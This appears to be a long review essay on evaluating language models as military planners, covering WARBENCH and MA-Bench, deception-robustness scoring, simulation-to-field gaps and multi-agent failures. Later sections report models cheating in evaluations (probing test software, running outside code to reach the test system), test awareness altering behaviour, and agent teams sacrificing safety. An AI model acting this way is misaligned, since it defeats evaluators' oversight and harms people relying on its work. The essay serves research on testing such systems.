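WARBENCH is the fullest public test of language models on missing and contradictory military information. Li and colleagues built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, mostly civil wars or insurgencies. They reduced large wars to single engagements and replaced the names of countries and places with labels such as "Nation A". In the published example, government troops in a besieged capital have to reopen a supply road. Rebels hold a six-storey building above the road, with a maternity hospital directly behind the building, and the troops' four tanks have 18 main-gun rounds in total.

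Nine general language models acted as the commander and wrote a plan for each scenario. Three were closed commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large open models, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. Three language models then graded each plan out of ten, and the benchmark reports the average on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan could earn up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops.

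To simulate missing information, Li and colleagues deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences. To simulate contradictory information, they replaced the same shares of the tactical data with conflicting reports from sources that looked credible. They chose the changes at random in advance, so every model faced the same gaps.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the nine models, scoring 0.84 on the intact scenarios, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered its score more than missing sentences did, and it scored 0.48 with 40% of the data contradicted. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the small models, planned poorly even on the intact scenarios, and its score fell from 0.17 to 0.06 with 40% of the data contradicted.

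Li and colleagues also read the plans to see what went wrong. Once more than 40% of the text was missing, the models simplified the problem around whatever was left and seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. If the information about terrain and civilians was gone but the troop numbers remained, for example, the plan often came down to comparing troop numbers. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one account and ignore the disagreement. This would be a serious fault in an AI planner, because the commander would receive a confident plan with no sign that other evidence contradicted it. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models did this.

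### How much of the loss is the model's fault

Li and colleagues describe the fall between 40% and 60% as a collapse past a critical threshold. There is a duller explanation. Briefings repeat themselves, and a fact disappears only when every sentence that states it has gone. If each important fact appears in two sentences, and a test deletes a share f of all sentences at random, about f² of the facts vanish completely. That curve is close to Claude's:

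| Sentences removed | Claude's score | Loss compared with intact | Facts that vanish if each appears twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 2% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.74 | 12% | 16% |
| 60% | 0.52 | 38% | 36% |

The match doesn't prove this happened, since the paper doesn't report how often facts were repeated. But the shape of the curve isn't evidence that reasoning broke down, because a planner that reasoned equally well throughout could produce the same curve.

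The scoring makes this worse because a plan earns all three points for targets only if it identifies every priority target correctly. If the only sentence that mentions a target has been removed from the briefing, a planner can't name that target without guessing. The published rubric makes no allowance for withheld facts, so some of the fall from 0.84 to 0.52 is due to the missing information itself. Measuring how much would require a reference plan from someone who read the same incomplete briefing.

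WARBENCH has no human plans, which would be a useful comparison. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave ten anonymised battles to both language models and military officers, but didn't degrade the information. Combining the two designs would show whether officers' scores also fall to about 0.5 when they lose 60% of a briefing, which seems quite likely.

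The test also gave models little reason to ask for clarification, though they were criticized for not asking. The example prompt requires a detailed, specific plan that covers troop allocation and timing. No one would have answered a question, and the rubric gives no points for asking one or for admitting doubt. At most, the two points for protecting one's own troops might reward keeping a reserve. A model that wrote "I can't recommend an attack until someone confirms what is in that building" would probably have scored badly. The models may well be overconfident, but their failure to ask is weak evidence of it because the scoring favored confident plans.

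### What the contradictory reports measure

The contradiction test is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues say in one place that they inject conflicting reports and in another that they replace data with them. If the true report stays in the briefing beside the false one, the planner can detect a conflict and should react to it. But there is no conflict to detect if the false report replaces the true one and nothing else mentions the subject, and the planner is then just wrong. At the 40% level, Claude scored 0.48, close to the 0.50 (0.6 × 0.84) expected of a planner that treated every report as true and lost credit in exact proportion to the share of false data.

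False information plausibly does more harm than missing information, but comparing the 0.48 with the 0.74 for missing information doesn't establish this, because the two tests change different material. The missing-information test deletes 40% of the sentences, which cover weather and background as well as tactics, whereas the contradiction test alters 40% of the tactical data.

The main limitation for studying deception is that information was replaced at random, whereas an enemy would falsify the reports that matter most, as in the example of the three crossings. Random falsehoods also don't support one another, since one might exaggerate the number of enemy tanks while another halves the enemy's fuel. However, few enemies could corrupt 40% of everything a headquarters knows. So 0.48 is a useful measure of how well Claude copes with a confused briefing, but Claude could do better or worse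 against a planned deception.

A smaller doubt is that the three models that did the grading, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine contestants. Language models sometimes favour their own writing. A constant bias of this kind would affect the ranking more than the losses from degraded information, because it would raise a model's scores with intact and degraded information alike. Li and colleagues checked the judges against human experts, and these three agreed with the experts in 85% to 93% of cases. But the check covered 27 scenarios and tested only whether a plan broke the laws of war. The tactical scores, which include every figure for degraded information, had no such check.

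A model that recognises a battle can fill in deleted facts from its training. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to recall. They also had a stronger statistical test, but it works only on open models, so they couldn't use it on Claude. Doumanas and colleagues asked the models to name each battle, and the models guessed wrong in all ten cases.

### Newer models

The WARBENCH runs date from January and February 2026, and every model in them now has a stronger successor. The closest thing to an update is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), published in October. It tests 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis, the step before anyone drafts a course of action. Each model reads a packet of ten to twelve staff documents on an invented crisis and writes a brief. The packets are deliberately incomplete, with some reports marked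 as unconfirmed and some figures that conflict between sources.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. All the models were better at repeating what the documents stated than at working out what they implied. In the part of the brief that lists what the commander still needs to find out, the models met only 31% of the requirements. In the part that lists known facts, they made 44% of the mistakes graders looked for. A typical mistake is treating an unconfirmed report as fact, which an enemy could exploit.

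These results suggest that newer models still have trouble with the limits of their information, but they don't show how much worse this makes the models' work. MA-Bench has no intact version of each packet for comparison and no human-written briefs, and no enemy planted the discrepancies. Most of the team works for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, although the results do little to promote AI planners.

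*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) examined missing information in live play. Fifteen models played 54 matches of a small strategy game in which each side sees only what its own units can detect. About 58% of the orders that broke the rules involved hidden or outdated information, such as a reference to a destroyed unit. The sample is small and the pairings were uneven, so it is weak evidence of which model is best. But the matches revealed a failure that a single written briefing can't, because players have to track changes as the battle moves on.

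### When the false story is consistent

The closest evidence on planned falsehoods comes from general language models reading news, not from military planning. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote false claims based on true articles and asked seven models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The models then saw the claims again with invented supporting evidence. One language model drafted this evidence, a second looked for weak points and a third rewrote it.

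GPT-5's average belief score for the subtlest false claims was 1.94 with no evidence, 1.72 with false evidence from an earlier method, and 3.91 after three rounds of rewriting. The earlier method's weak fakes therefore seem to have slightly lowered its belief in the claims. Across the models, belief in false claims rose by 93% on average. In 29% of cases, cautious advice, such as to wait for confirmation, became riskier.

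A tester who had used only the earlier method would have concluded that GPT-5 was very hard to fool. Testers could easily draw the same conclusion about a planner that has faced only clumsy decoys.

The models' errors were understandable, though, because they couldn't check any of the evidence, and human experts rated nearly 90% of the invented evidence as credible. Believing credible evidence is normally right. A planner should do better if it can send a drone to look, and the test should allow this.

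### Average and worst-case scores

GPT-5's results also show why one number can't summarise how well a model resists deception. The number depends on which deceptions the tester includes and how they are combined. Let s(d) be the planner's success rate against deception d, and w(d) the weight that the tester gives to that deception, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

average performance = Σ w(d) s(d)

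worst-case performance = the smallest s(d).

Suppose a test contains 100 equally weighted deceptions, and the planner always succeeds against 99 of them and always fails against the other one. Its average success rate is 99%. But an enemy who has found the deception that works has no reason to try any other, so the planner's success rate against that enemy will stay at 0%.

The figure that matters depends on what the enemy knows. If he picks blindly, the commander can expect 99%. If there is a 30% chance that he knows the weakness, and he otherwise picks at random, the commander can expect 0.7 × 99%, or about 69%. Nobody can measure that 30% on a test range, because it depends on whether the enemy has obtained the planner or something like it, and on how many battles he has had to watch it. An average is therefore a reasonable score for noise, which nobody chooses in order to defeat the planner,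 but a poor one for deception.

Random sampling is also likely to miss the weakness. A tester who tries 20 of the 100 deceptions has a 20% chance of including the one that works, and will otherwise report a perfect score. Real lists are far longer. If an enemy can falsify any six of 30 reports, there are 593,775 ways to choose the six, and about 9.3 billion combinations if each chosen report can take five false values.

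A worst-case test is useful only if the simulated enemy's abilities are limited. An enemy who could falsify every report would beat any planner, so every planner would score zero. Testers have to state how many reports the enemy can corrupt, from which kinds of sensor, and with how much effort. They learn more by repeating the test with several limits. One planner might fail when a single report is false and another only when four are, which a buyer would want to know.

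### Searching for the worst case

Testers can't try billions of combinations, so they use software to search for damaging ones. The search starts with a varied set of false stories, runs the planner against each, and keeps those that did the most damage. It then alters and combines them, runs the planner again, and repeats until time or money runs out. COA-Bench used a very simple version when it drew several enemy plans and kept the highest-scoring one. The search described here differs by using the planner's failures to guide the next attempt.

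*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed methods of writing false documents with an adaptive method that learned from the model's reactions. It tested search agents, which are language models that answer questions by looking things up, so the results are not about AI planners. On one set of questions, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 88% of the time with no interference. Its accuracy fell to 67% and 37% under two fixed methods, and to 11% after one round of the adaptive method. The gap was smaller for some models and question sets, but the adaptive method usually lowered accuracy much more than the fixed methods did.

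The same experiment shows how hard it is to know when to stop searching. Another model, GLM-5.1, started at 92% and fell to 30% in the first round. Between rounds, Wang and colleagues told the models about the methods that the search had already used. In the second and third rounds, GLM-5.1 stayed between 78% and 82%. The warning may have closed off most of the methods that would work, or the search may have missed something equally damaging, and the score would look the same in both cases.

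A search can miss the worst case for several reasons. Like a learned opponent, it can't use a trick that the simulator leaves out, such as false radio traffic. It can also miss a deception that needs two parts. Suppose a planner acts on a report only when two different sensors agree. A search that alters one report at a time discards the first false report because it changes nothing, though adding a second would have sent the whole force the wrong way. The result also applies only to the version of the planner that was tested. After a software update, the old worst case may be harmless and a new one may exist.

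If a search for deceptions finds one that beats the planner nine times in ten, the planner's true worst case is at least about that bad. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the planner may be robust or the search may be weak. Testers can check the search by planting a known weakness in a copy of the planner and seeing whether the search finds it.

Searches can also make a planner look worse than it is, because they pick out bad luck along with real weaknesses. If a planner succeeds 90% of the time against each of 100 deceptions, and testers run each deception ten times, there is a 72% chance that at least one will show six or fewer successes, even though none is harder for the planner than the rest. Testers should rerun the apparent worst case with fresh random draws before reporting it.

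### What a fair score should reward

Testers should judge a plan by the information the planner had, and score it against several possible enemy situations. If they run each plan only against the actual enemy positions, a planner that commits everything to one lucky guess will beat a careful one. Scoring across several situations, as in the rehearsal of the armoured reserve, removes most of that advantage and rewards plans that hedge.

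A planner should get credit for requesting information only if the request is useful. Otherwise, it could score well by always asking for more and never fighting. To measure usefulness, the test can answer each request but deduct the time needed to get the answer. For example, a planner that asks for a drone over the eastern bridge loses 40 minutes and receives a report with realistic errors. The request is useful if the report improves the final result more than the delay worsens it. Similarly, holding a reserve has no value in a test that ends when the planner submits its plan, so the simulation has to continue, deliver new reports and let the planner commit the reserve.

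MA-Bench already has some of this in written form. Its graders look for particular requirements, such as stating what the commander still needs to know, and for particular mistakes, such as presenting a moderate-confidence judgement as confirmed. The score is

(weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) / total weight of requirements.

A brief might be graded on three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points, with 9 points deducted for one possible mistake. A brief that meets all three requirements but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. One that misses the smallest requirement but avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.88. Scoring the second brief higher seems right for a planner that may face deception.

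The two qualities are also partly separate, since GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes of the 20 models but came fifth on the overall score. However, the penalties are the least reliable part of the system. Human planners often disagreed about whether a brief contained a listed mistake, and the software judge agreed with them less on these mistakes than on other parts of the scoring. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured whether judges favoured models from their own company and found an effect of at most 0.03. WARBENCH doesn't report a similar measurement.

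Testers should also score the planner's actions, regardless of what it writes about the evidence. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that in simulated tasks with software tools, language models sometimes acted on false notices after saying they distrusted them. A planner has still been deceived if it notes that a report may be a deception but sends a brigade north because of it.

### The cost of too much suspicion

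A planner that believes nothing can do well in a test made up entirely of deceptions, but it would fail badly in the field, where most reports are true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and a suspicious planner rejects 90% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. It rejects 45 false reports and 190 true ones, so about four in five of its rejections are mistakes. This is worthwhile only if acting on a false report does more than about 4.2 times as much harm as ignoring a true one. If half of the 1,000 reports are false, the same planner rejects 450 false ones and only 100 true ones, and appears to perform very well. The mix of true and false reports in a test can therefore determine whether suspicion seems worthwhile.

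For this reason, a score needs to show separately how often the planner rejects false reports and how often it acts on true ones. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) does this for claims about cause and effect. On the simplest level of its test, GPT-5.2 rejected every invalid claim but accepted only 90% of the valid ones, which the paper calls a "Skepticism Trap". The model would have had a perfect score if only the invalid claims were counted. For search agents, Wang and colleagues separately count the cases in which false documents mislead the agent and those in which they leave it unable to decide. Indecision in a military planner also harms the commander, and causing it may be enough for an enemy's purposes.

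Warning models about false information doesn't always reduce their accuracy much when the information is true. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added one sentence to the instructions of debating language models, warning them that the extra information might be unreliable. When every agent had received a false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points when the agents voted. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. These results are encouraging, and the warning would be easy to try on an AI planner. But these were question-and-answer tasks, and a real six-point loss would matter in a battle, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. In *Beyond Belief*, a warning gave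 only partial protection, and training models to resist false notices made some of them less useful.

The true reports in a test should include surprising ones, because a suspicious planner will reject those. Real attacks often begin with a report that doesn't fit. An enemy can also create the suspicion on purpose, by staging several obvious false alarms in the south until the planner learns to ignore reports from there, and then attacking there. A planner that had learned to reject all of those false alarms would have a perfect record until the attack began.

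## Why behaviour in simulation differs from behaviour in the field

A planner can handle false reports well in a test and still fail in a war because the simulation was inaccurate in other ways. For example, the plan that keeps the armoured reserve in the centre might stop a southern attack in 60% of simulated runs but only 40% of real ones. The simulated tanks may drive too fast for a wet road. Real crews may need half an hour to get moving when the simulator allows ten minutes, or a real enemy may attack while the reserve is refuelling, which the simulated one never does. Real columns may block each other at a crossroads that either could have passed alone. The planner may have won some of its simulated battles by sending tanks through a wood that the programmers forgot to make impassable. It may also have recognised the test and trusted the reports less than it would in a war. Running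 the simulation more often fixes none of these problems, and fixing one does not fix the others.

No public account of COA-GPT, IFPV, Maven or Thunderforge compares the same planner's behaviour in a digital twin and in operations. The evidence on how the two differ therefore comes from robots and from language models doing other tasks.

### Physics, sensors and timing

Robotics researchers have the longest experience with physical errors in simulation. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists among the causes friction, mass and inertia, which are hard to model precisely, and wear, which changes how a machine moves as it ages. Real camera images differ from rendered ones, and real sensors take readings at different intervals from simulated ones. The delay between sensing and acting also differs.

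An AI planner doesn't control vehicles directly, so these errors affect it through wrong travel times, detection ranges and delays. Whether an error matters depends on how much slack the plan has. Suppose the reserve must reach the southern flank within 60 minutes, and the simulator puts the drive at 50. If real tanks are 10% slower than simulated ones, they still arrive in time, after about 56 minutes. If they are 20% slower, they take more than 62 minutes, and a plan that looked safe in simulation fails every time.

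The sensor errors that matter most for deception involve decoys. Engineers can measure how often a thermal camera misidentifies their own rubber tank as a real one on a dry range in June. That error rate may not hold in the field, because the enemy's rubber tank may be better made and cold rain changes how both decoys and real tanks look to the camera.

### How small errors add up

Because a plan has many steps, a simulator that is slightly wrong at each step can be badly wrong about the outcome. The size of that final error can be calculated.

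A mission can be divided into H steps. At each step, the simulator assigns probabilities to what happens next. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event. For example, if a column can only cross a bridge or fail to cross, and the simulator gives it a 99% chance of crossing when the real chance is 98%, the distance is 0.01. Suppose the distance is never more than e in any situation.

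Now imagine replacing the simulated steps with real ones, one at a time. Before any replacement the whole mission is simulated, and after H replacements it is all real. Each replacement changes the probabilities at a single step. From every situation that could follow that step, the mission has some chance of success between 0 and 1. Moving at most e of the probability from some of these situations to others can therefore change the overall chance of success by at most e. After H replacements, the total change is at most

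H × e.

With e = 0.01 and 20 steps, the simulated chance of success can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

An error of nearly that size can happen. Suppose a convoy drives 20 legs, each with a 1% chance of a breakdown that ends the mission, and the simulator leaves out breakdowns. Simulated success is 100%, and real success is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This 18-point gap is more than three times the difference between the two plans for the reserve, which scored 66% and 61%. A twin with a one-point error at each step could easily rank them in the wrong order.

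H × e is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller because errors can cancel. For example, a column that loses five minutes at one bridge may make up the time on the next road. The limit is uninformative for long operations, since with e = 0.01 it reaches 100 percentage points at 100 steps. It is also hard to establish that e is as low as 0.01. Testers need about 9,600 real observations to measure a single roughly even chance to within one percentage point, and no army has observed that many columns crossing the same kind of bridge under fire.

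The calculation assumes that the plan and the enemy's policy are the same in the simulator and in the field. The plan may still contain rules, such as committing the reserve when two kinds of sensor agree. If an enemy who used decoys in 70% of his southern attacks starts using them in every one, the probabilities at that step change by 0.3. That alone can change the chance of success by up to 30 percentage points, which is more than the combined effect of small physical errors over 20 steps.

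The simulation and the real mission must also start from the same situation. When a digital twin loads rubber decoy tanks as real ones, its scores can be far too high even if every later step is perfect.

### People, and an enemy who reacts

Simulated people tend to be more orderly than real ones. In the George Mason game, for example, the specialists who reviewed the language model playing Russia found it too rational. The same problem affects one's own side, because a rehearsal normally assumes that the commander carries out the plan as written. Suppose the plan is to wait, which stops a southern attack 60% of the time, while sending the reserve north stops it 20% of the time. The rehearsal would correctly show that following the plan succeeds 60% of the time. But if the commander, under pressure, sends the reserve north too early three times in ten, the real success rate is 0.7 × 60% +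 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

Using a system can change the conditions it was built for. Behdin and colleagues give the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, where each driver the software assigns then moves, changing the choices available for the next passenger. Unlike Lyft's drivers, an enemy is trying to defeat the software. Testers can fit a simulated adversary only to the enemy's past behaviour, which doesn't include any response to a planner that hasn't yet entered service. Once the enemy notices that the reserve moves only when cameras and radio intercepts agree, he has a reason to put transmitters beside his rubber decoy tanks. A simulated adversary that was accurate during testing may therefore become less accurate the more the planner is used.

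Behdin and colleagues also point out that goals change after a system enters service. A commander who wanted to hold ground in the first week may want to save ammunition in the third, and a planner tuned to the earlier goal will keep recommending plans that use too much ammunition.

### Robot swarms in the simulator and on the floor

Researchers can run the same control software in a simulator and then on small real robots. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) did this with three TurtleBot 4s, which are wheeled research robots. In the simulator, either a person or a previously trained program demonstrated each task for the whole swarm. The learning software then adjusted its own controller until the swarm's behaviour resembled the demonstration.

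The six missions were to stand still, drive at full speed, drive at a steady 0.1 metres per second, gather, spread out, and carry virtual items between two zones. For each mission, Kraus and Kuckling trained ten controllers, five from each source of demonstrations. They ran each controller five times in simulation. They also ran each one once on the real robots, except in the carrying mission, which needed a ground sensor that the real robots lacked.

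The real robots also had a protection layer that overrode the controller when it detected a likely collision and turned the robot on the spot until the way was clear. The simulator had no such layer, and robots there were allowed to bump into each other. On the real floor, robots meant to gather stopped farther apart, and robots meant to drive at full speed kept slowing down and turning away. Both missions scored worse than in simulation, while the steady-speed mission scored better. The standing-still and spreading-out missions changed little, because the robots seldom met.

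Kraus and Kuckling attribute most of the difference to the protection layer, which is plausible for the two missions that got worse. But they didn't rerun the simulation with the layer added. The real arena also had half the area of the simulated one, and the real controllers issued ten commands a second instead of one.

The faster commands could explain the better result at steady speed. In the simulator, the controllers managed their speed by stopping and starting at random, so the swarm was usually too fast or too slow. A real robot that gets a new command every tenth of a second may not have time to stop or speed up fully, which would keep its speed closer to the middle.

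A military twin could easily leave out a similar component, such as the software that sends a drone home when it loses its radio link. In the TurtleBot results, the differences between the simulator and the real floor made some simulated scores too high and another too low, so deducting a standard ten points from each would not correct the error.

Group behaviour can be hard to predict even from careful measurements of individuals. In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used small robots that turn left when they detect anything and right when they don't. Under the right conditions, a group of these robots forms a rotating circle, although they aren't programmed to form one. The researchers measured how individual robots moved, built a simple simulator from the measurements, and ran 56 simulations with different speeds and turning rates.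 Depending on these settings, the simulated robots formed a circle, an ellipse, colliding clusters or separate groups.

Only five of nine experiments with real robots matched the simulator. With so few trials, the true rate of agreement could be from about 21% to 86%. Vega and colleagues also deliberately kept the simulator simple, because they wanted it only to suggest which physical experiments to try.

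Experiments with these swarms can show that a missing component changes group behaviour and that the effect varies by mission, but not how large the gap between simulation and the field would be for an army. The TurtleBot study used three identical robots on a flat floor, with no enemy, commander or supply problem. A brigade has thousands of people, some of whom will notice that a plan is going wrong and improvise, which could either narrow the gap or widen it.

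### Why tests of single agents miss group failures

An accurate test of one agent can mislead testers about how a group will behave. Suppose nine supply columns each choose between two fuel points, and each point can serve five columns. Testers examine one column and find that it picks each point half the time. They would get this result whether the columns choose independently or all react the same way to the same traffic report. If the columns choose independently, neither point is overloaded in 252 of the 512 possible combinations, or about 49% of the time. If they all react the same way to the report, they all drive to the same point and overload it every time.

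*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine language-model agents that had to divide themselves between two services. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether they all received the same number or each received a different one, but the groups' results differed markedly. An enemy can supply the shared input. If one false report reaches every unit's planner, the planners may all make the same mistake at the same moment, and testing one planner at a time won't show the consequences.

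Some planning systems, including Thunderforge, are teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. Both the single agent and the team had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much of each to give up.

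In about 30 runs of each set-up, the teams generally gave up more safety than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On another task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's team lost only three points, the smallest loss of the five. A tester who had seen only the single agent's scores and the team's recommender would have had no warning of the team's large drop in sepsis detection.

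The transcripts suggest that one reason is what Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Each coder had one module to write. Compared with single agents, the teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on this task. The difference shrank to four points when the analysis adjusted for whether a run included testing, noticing and fixing. This adjustment can't prove the cause, and the link was weaker for the recommender. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

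In a planning team, one agent might merge the sensor reports, another plan the routes and a third check the fuel. Each could do its job correctly without any of them checking whether one set of decoys had produced all the reports. The experiment had no enemy and no false information, so it doesn't show that planning teams fail this way, but it is a good reason to test the whole team.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for a shared resource, as military units compete for the same artillery. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one setting, four to 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single coordinator acting for everyone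 achieved 64%.

Larger teams also had fewer active members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. A planner tested with the agents of one military company may therefore behave quite differently when a whole brigade uses it.

Timing caused problems in another setting, where agents placed group orders and bookings. One user's special request had been sent to the agent making the final commitment in at least 94% of cases, but it was in that agent's input at the time of commitment in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the agent from committing until it had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% without the rule. A military planning agent would make the same mistake if it committed the reserve before reading a warning from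 the south.

More communication doesn't always help. In a third setting, a medical clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message one another directly. With better instructions, teams with direct messaging beat the coordinator 95% to 84%.

Both studies are evidence that a test can miss serious failures simply because it has too few agents. They are simulations, so they don't measure the gap between simulation and the field.

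### Plans that exploit the simulator

A system that searches for high scores will also find the simulator's mistakes. In the TurtleBot study, some controllers trained directly on the full-speed score made the robots drive in tight circles, which kept their forward speed high and avoided the walls but would be useless for getting anywhere. The TigerClaw score prevents a similar exploit by penalising retreats over a bridge, so a plan can't gain points by driving one unit back and forth.

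A planner can also exploit subtle flaws in the simulator. Suppose it tries 100 plans, each of which would succeed 60% of the time in the field, and the simulator's flaws add a normally distributed error to each plan's score, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The planner will recommend the plan with the highest score, which will be about 72% on average. Running that plan another 10,000 times won't expose the problem, because the same flaw affects every run. The winning score becomes more inflated as the planner tries more plans.

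Language models sometimes go further and attack the test itself. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes simulated hacking tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. Every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. When a set-up error made one task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test system. When asked about their cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time.

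The institute names military decision-making as an area where unintended actions could do serious harm. In a test of deception, a planner with access to the simulator's files could look up which tanks are rubber decoys. Planners may cheat less often than models do in these hacking tests, since hacking tasks require a model to look for ways around obstacles. But a tester should still check how a planner detected a decoy before crediting it.

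### Test awareness

Test awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably evaluating it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the model to adapt its behaviour. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), gives a figure for the first definition. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. No such rate is known for military planners.

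A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on behaviour using the model's internal activity as well as its words. Test awareness seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about how the behaviour changed or by how much. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be able to recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that two Claude models differed in how often they raised the possibility unprompted, although both could distinguish evaluations from real use.

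A planner that recognises a deception test could easily look better than it is, because it has good reason to expect decoys. In the example of the armoured reserve, a single report of tanks in the north justifies sending the reserve there if the enemy never uses decoys, but not if he uses them in every southern attack. A planner that expects decoys in tests but not in war will therefore hold the reserve in the test and send it north in the war. Both decisions are sound given what the planner expects, but the test score does not predict what it will do in the field. Officers on exercise have a similar advantage, because they know that someone has probably planned a surprise for them.

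A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security incident in which Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the real people it was targeting were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers mistakenly told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. If a military staff uses the same planner and screens for a rehearsal and an operation on the same day, the planner may have little evidence to tell them apart.

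## Methods for narrowing the gap between simulation and field

Some causes of the gap are much easier to fix than others. Engineers can time a real tank on a wet road and correct the simulator, but they can't measure how an enemy will react to a planner he hasn't faced yet. The methods below address different causes. All of them depend on data, and the enemy can introduce deception wherever he influences it.

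| Method | What goes in | What changes | Cause of the gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Field measurements | The simulator's settings | Wrong speeds, detection rates and delays |
| Domain randomisation | A range for each uncertain setting | The settings, from run to run | Values that nobody can measure well |
| Mixing real and simulated data | A few real examples among many simulated ones | What the AI system learns | Details the simulator leaves out |
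| Hardware in the loop | Real sensors, radios or vehicles | Real equipment replaces part of the simulation | Artificial images, wrong timing, missing components |
| Learning after deployment | Results from operations | The AI system, while it is in use | Conditions that change after testing |
| Live exercises with decoys | Troops, vehicles and dummies on a range | Real people and terrain replace simulated ones | Human behaviour and, in part, an enemy who reacts |

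### Calibrating the simulator to field data

To calibrate a simulator, engineers measure something in the field and adjust the settings until the simulation reproduces it. Suppose the simulated armoured reserve reaches the southern flank in 50 minutes, but real practice drives take about 60. Engineers could cut the simulated tanks' speed by a sixth, or keep the speed and add ten minutes for the crews to get moving. Either change gives 60 minutes, but on a road half as long, the slower tanks would take 30 minutes and the delayed ones 35. Engineers therefore need drives of several lengths to find out which setting was wrong, and they should leave at least one drive out of the calibration to check the result.

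A robot swarm provides the clearest success. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) looked for the group behaviours that eight small wheeled robots could produce. Each robot has one speed and turning rate for when its sensor detects another robot, and a second pair for when it doesn't. The researchers began by watching the real robots, which cost about $80 each. When two of them collided, they often got stuck, while simulated robots slid past each other without friction. The original sensor missed other robots half the time at 25 centimetres. At full speed, the robots had too little time to detect one another.

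Mattson and colleagues then added friction to the simulator, lowered its speed cap from 20 to 9 centimetres per second, and gave the real robots a better distance sensor and a bumper. Their software searched thousands of simulated controllers for unusual behaviour and returned 60, half of which produced a recognisable group behaviour: gathering, spreading out, or following one another in a circle. On the real robots, 20 of these 30 controllers worked on the first try and 27 worked within three tries. With a mostly unadjusted simulator, the search found 18 such controllers, and only five worked within three tries. Some of the failed behaviours relied on the simulator's errors, such as sliding along frictionless walls.

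The researchers judged whether the swarm as a whole did the right thing, not whether each robot followed its simulated path. That standard is sensible for a circle of identical robots but less suitable for a plan in which the one bridging unit has to reach the river first, because a brigade can arrive in roughly the right place with that unit on the wrong road. A commander also rarely gets three tries, so 20 out of 30 is the more relevant figure. Part of the improvement came from rebuilding the robots, which an army can't do with the enemy's equipment.

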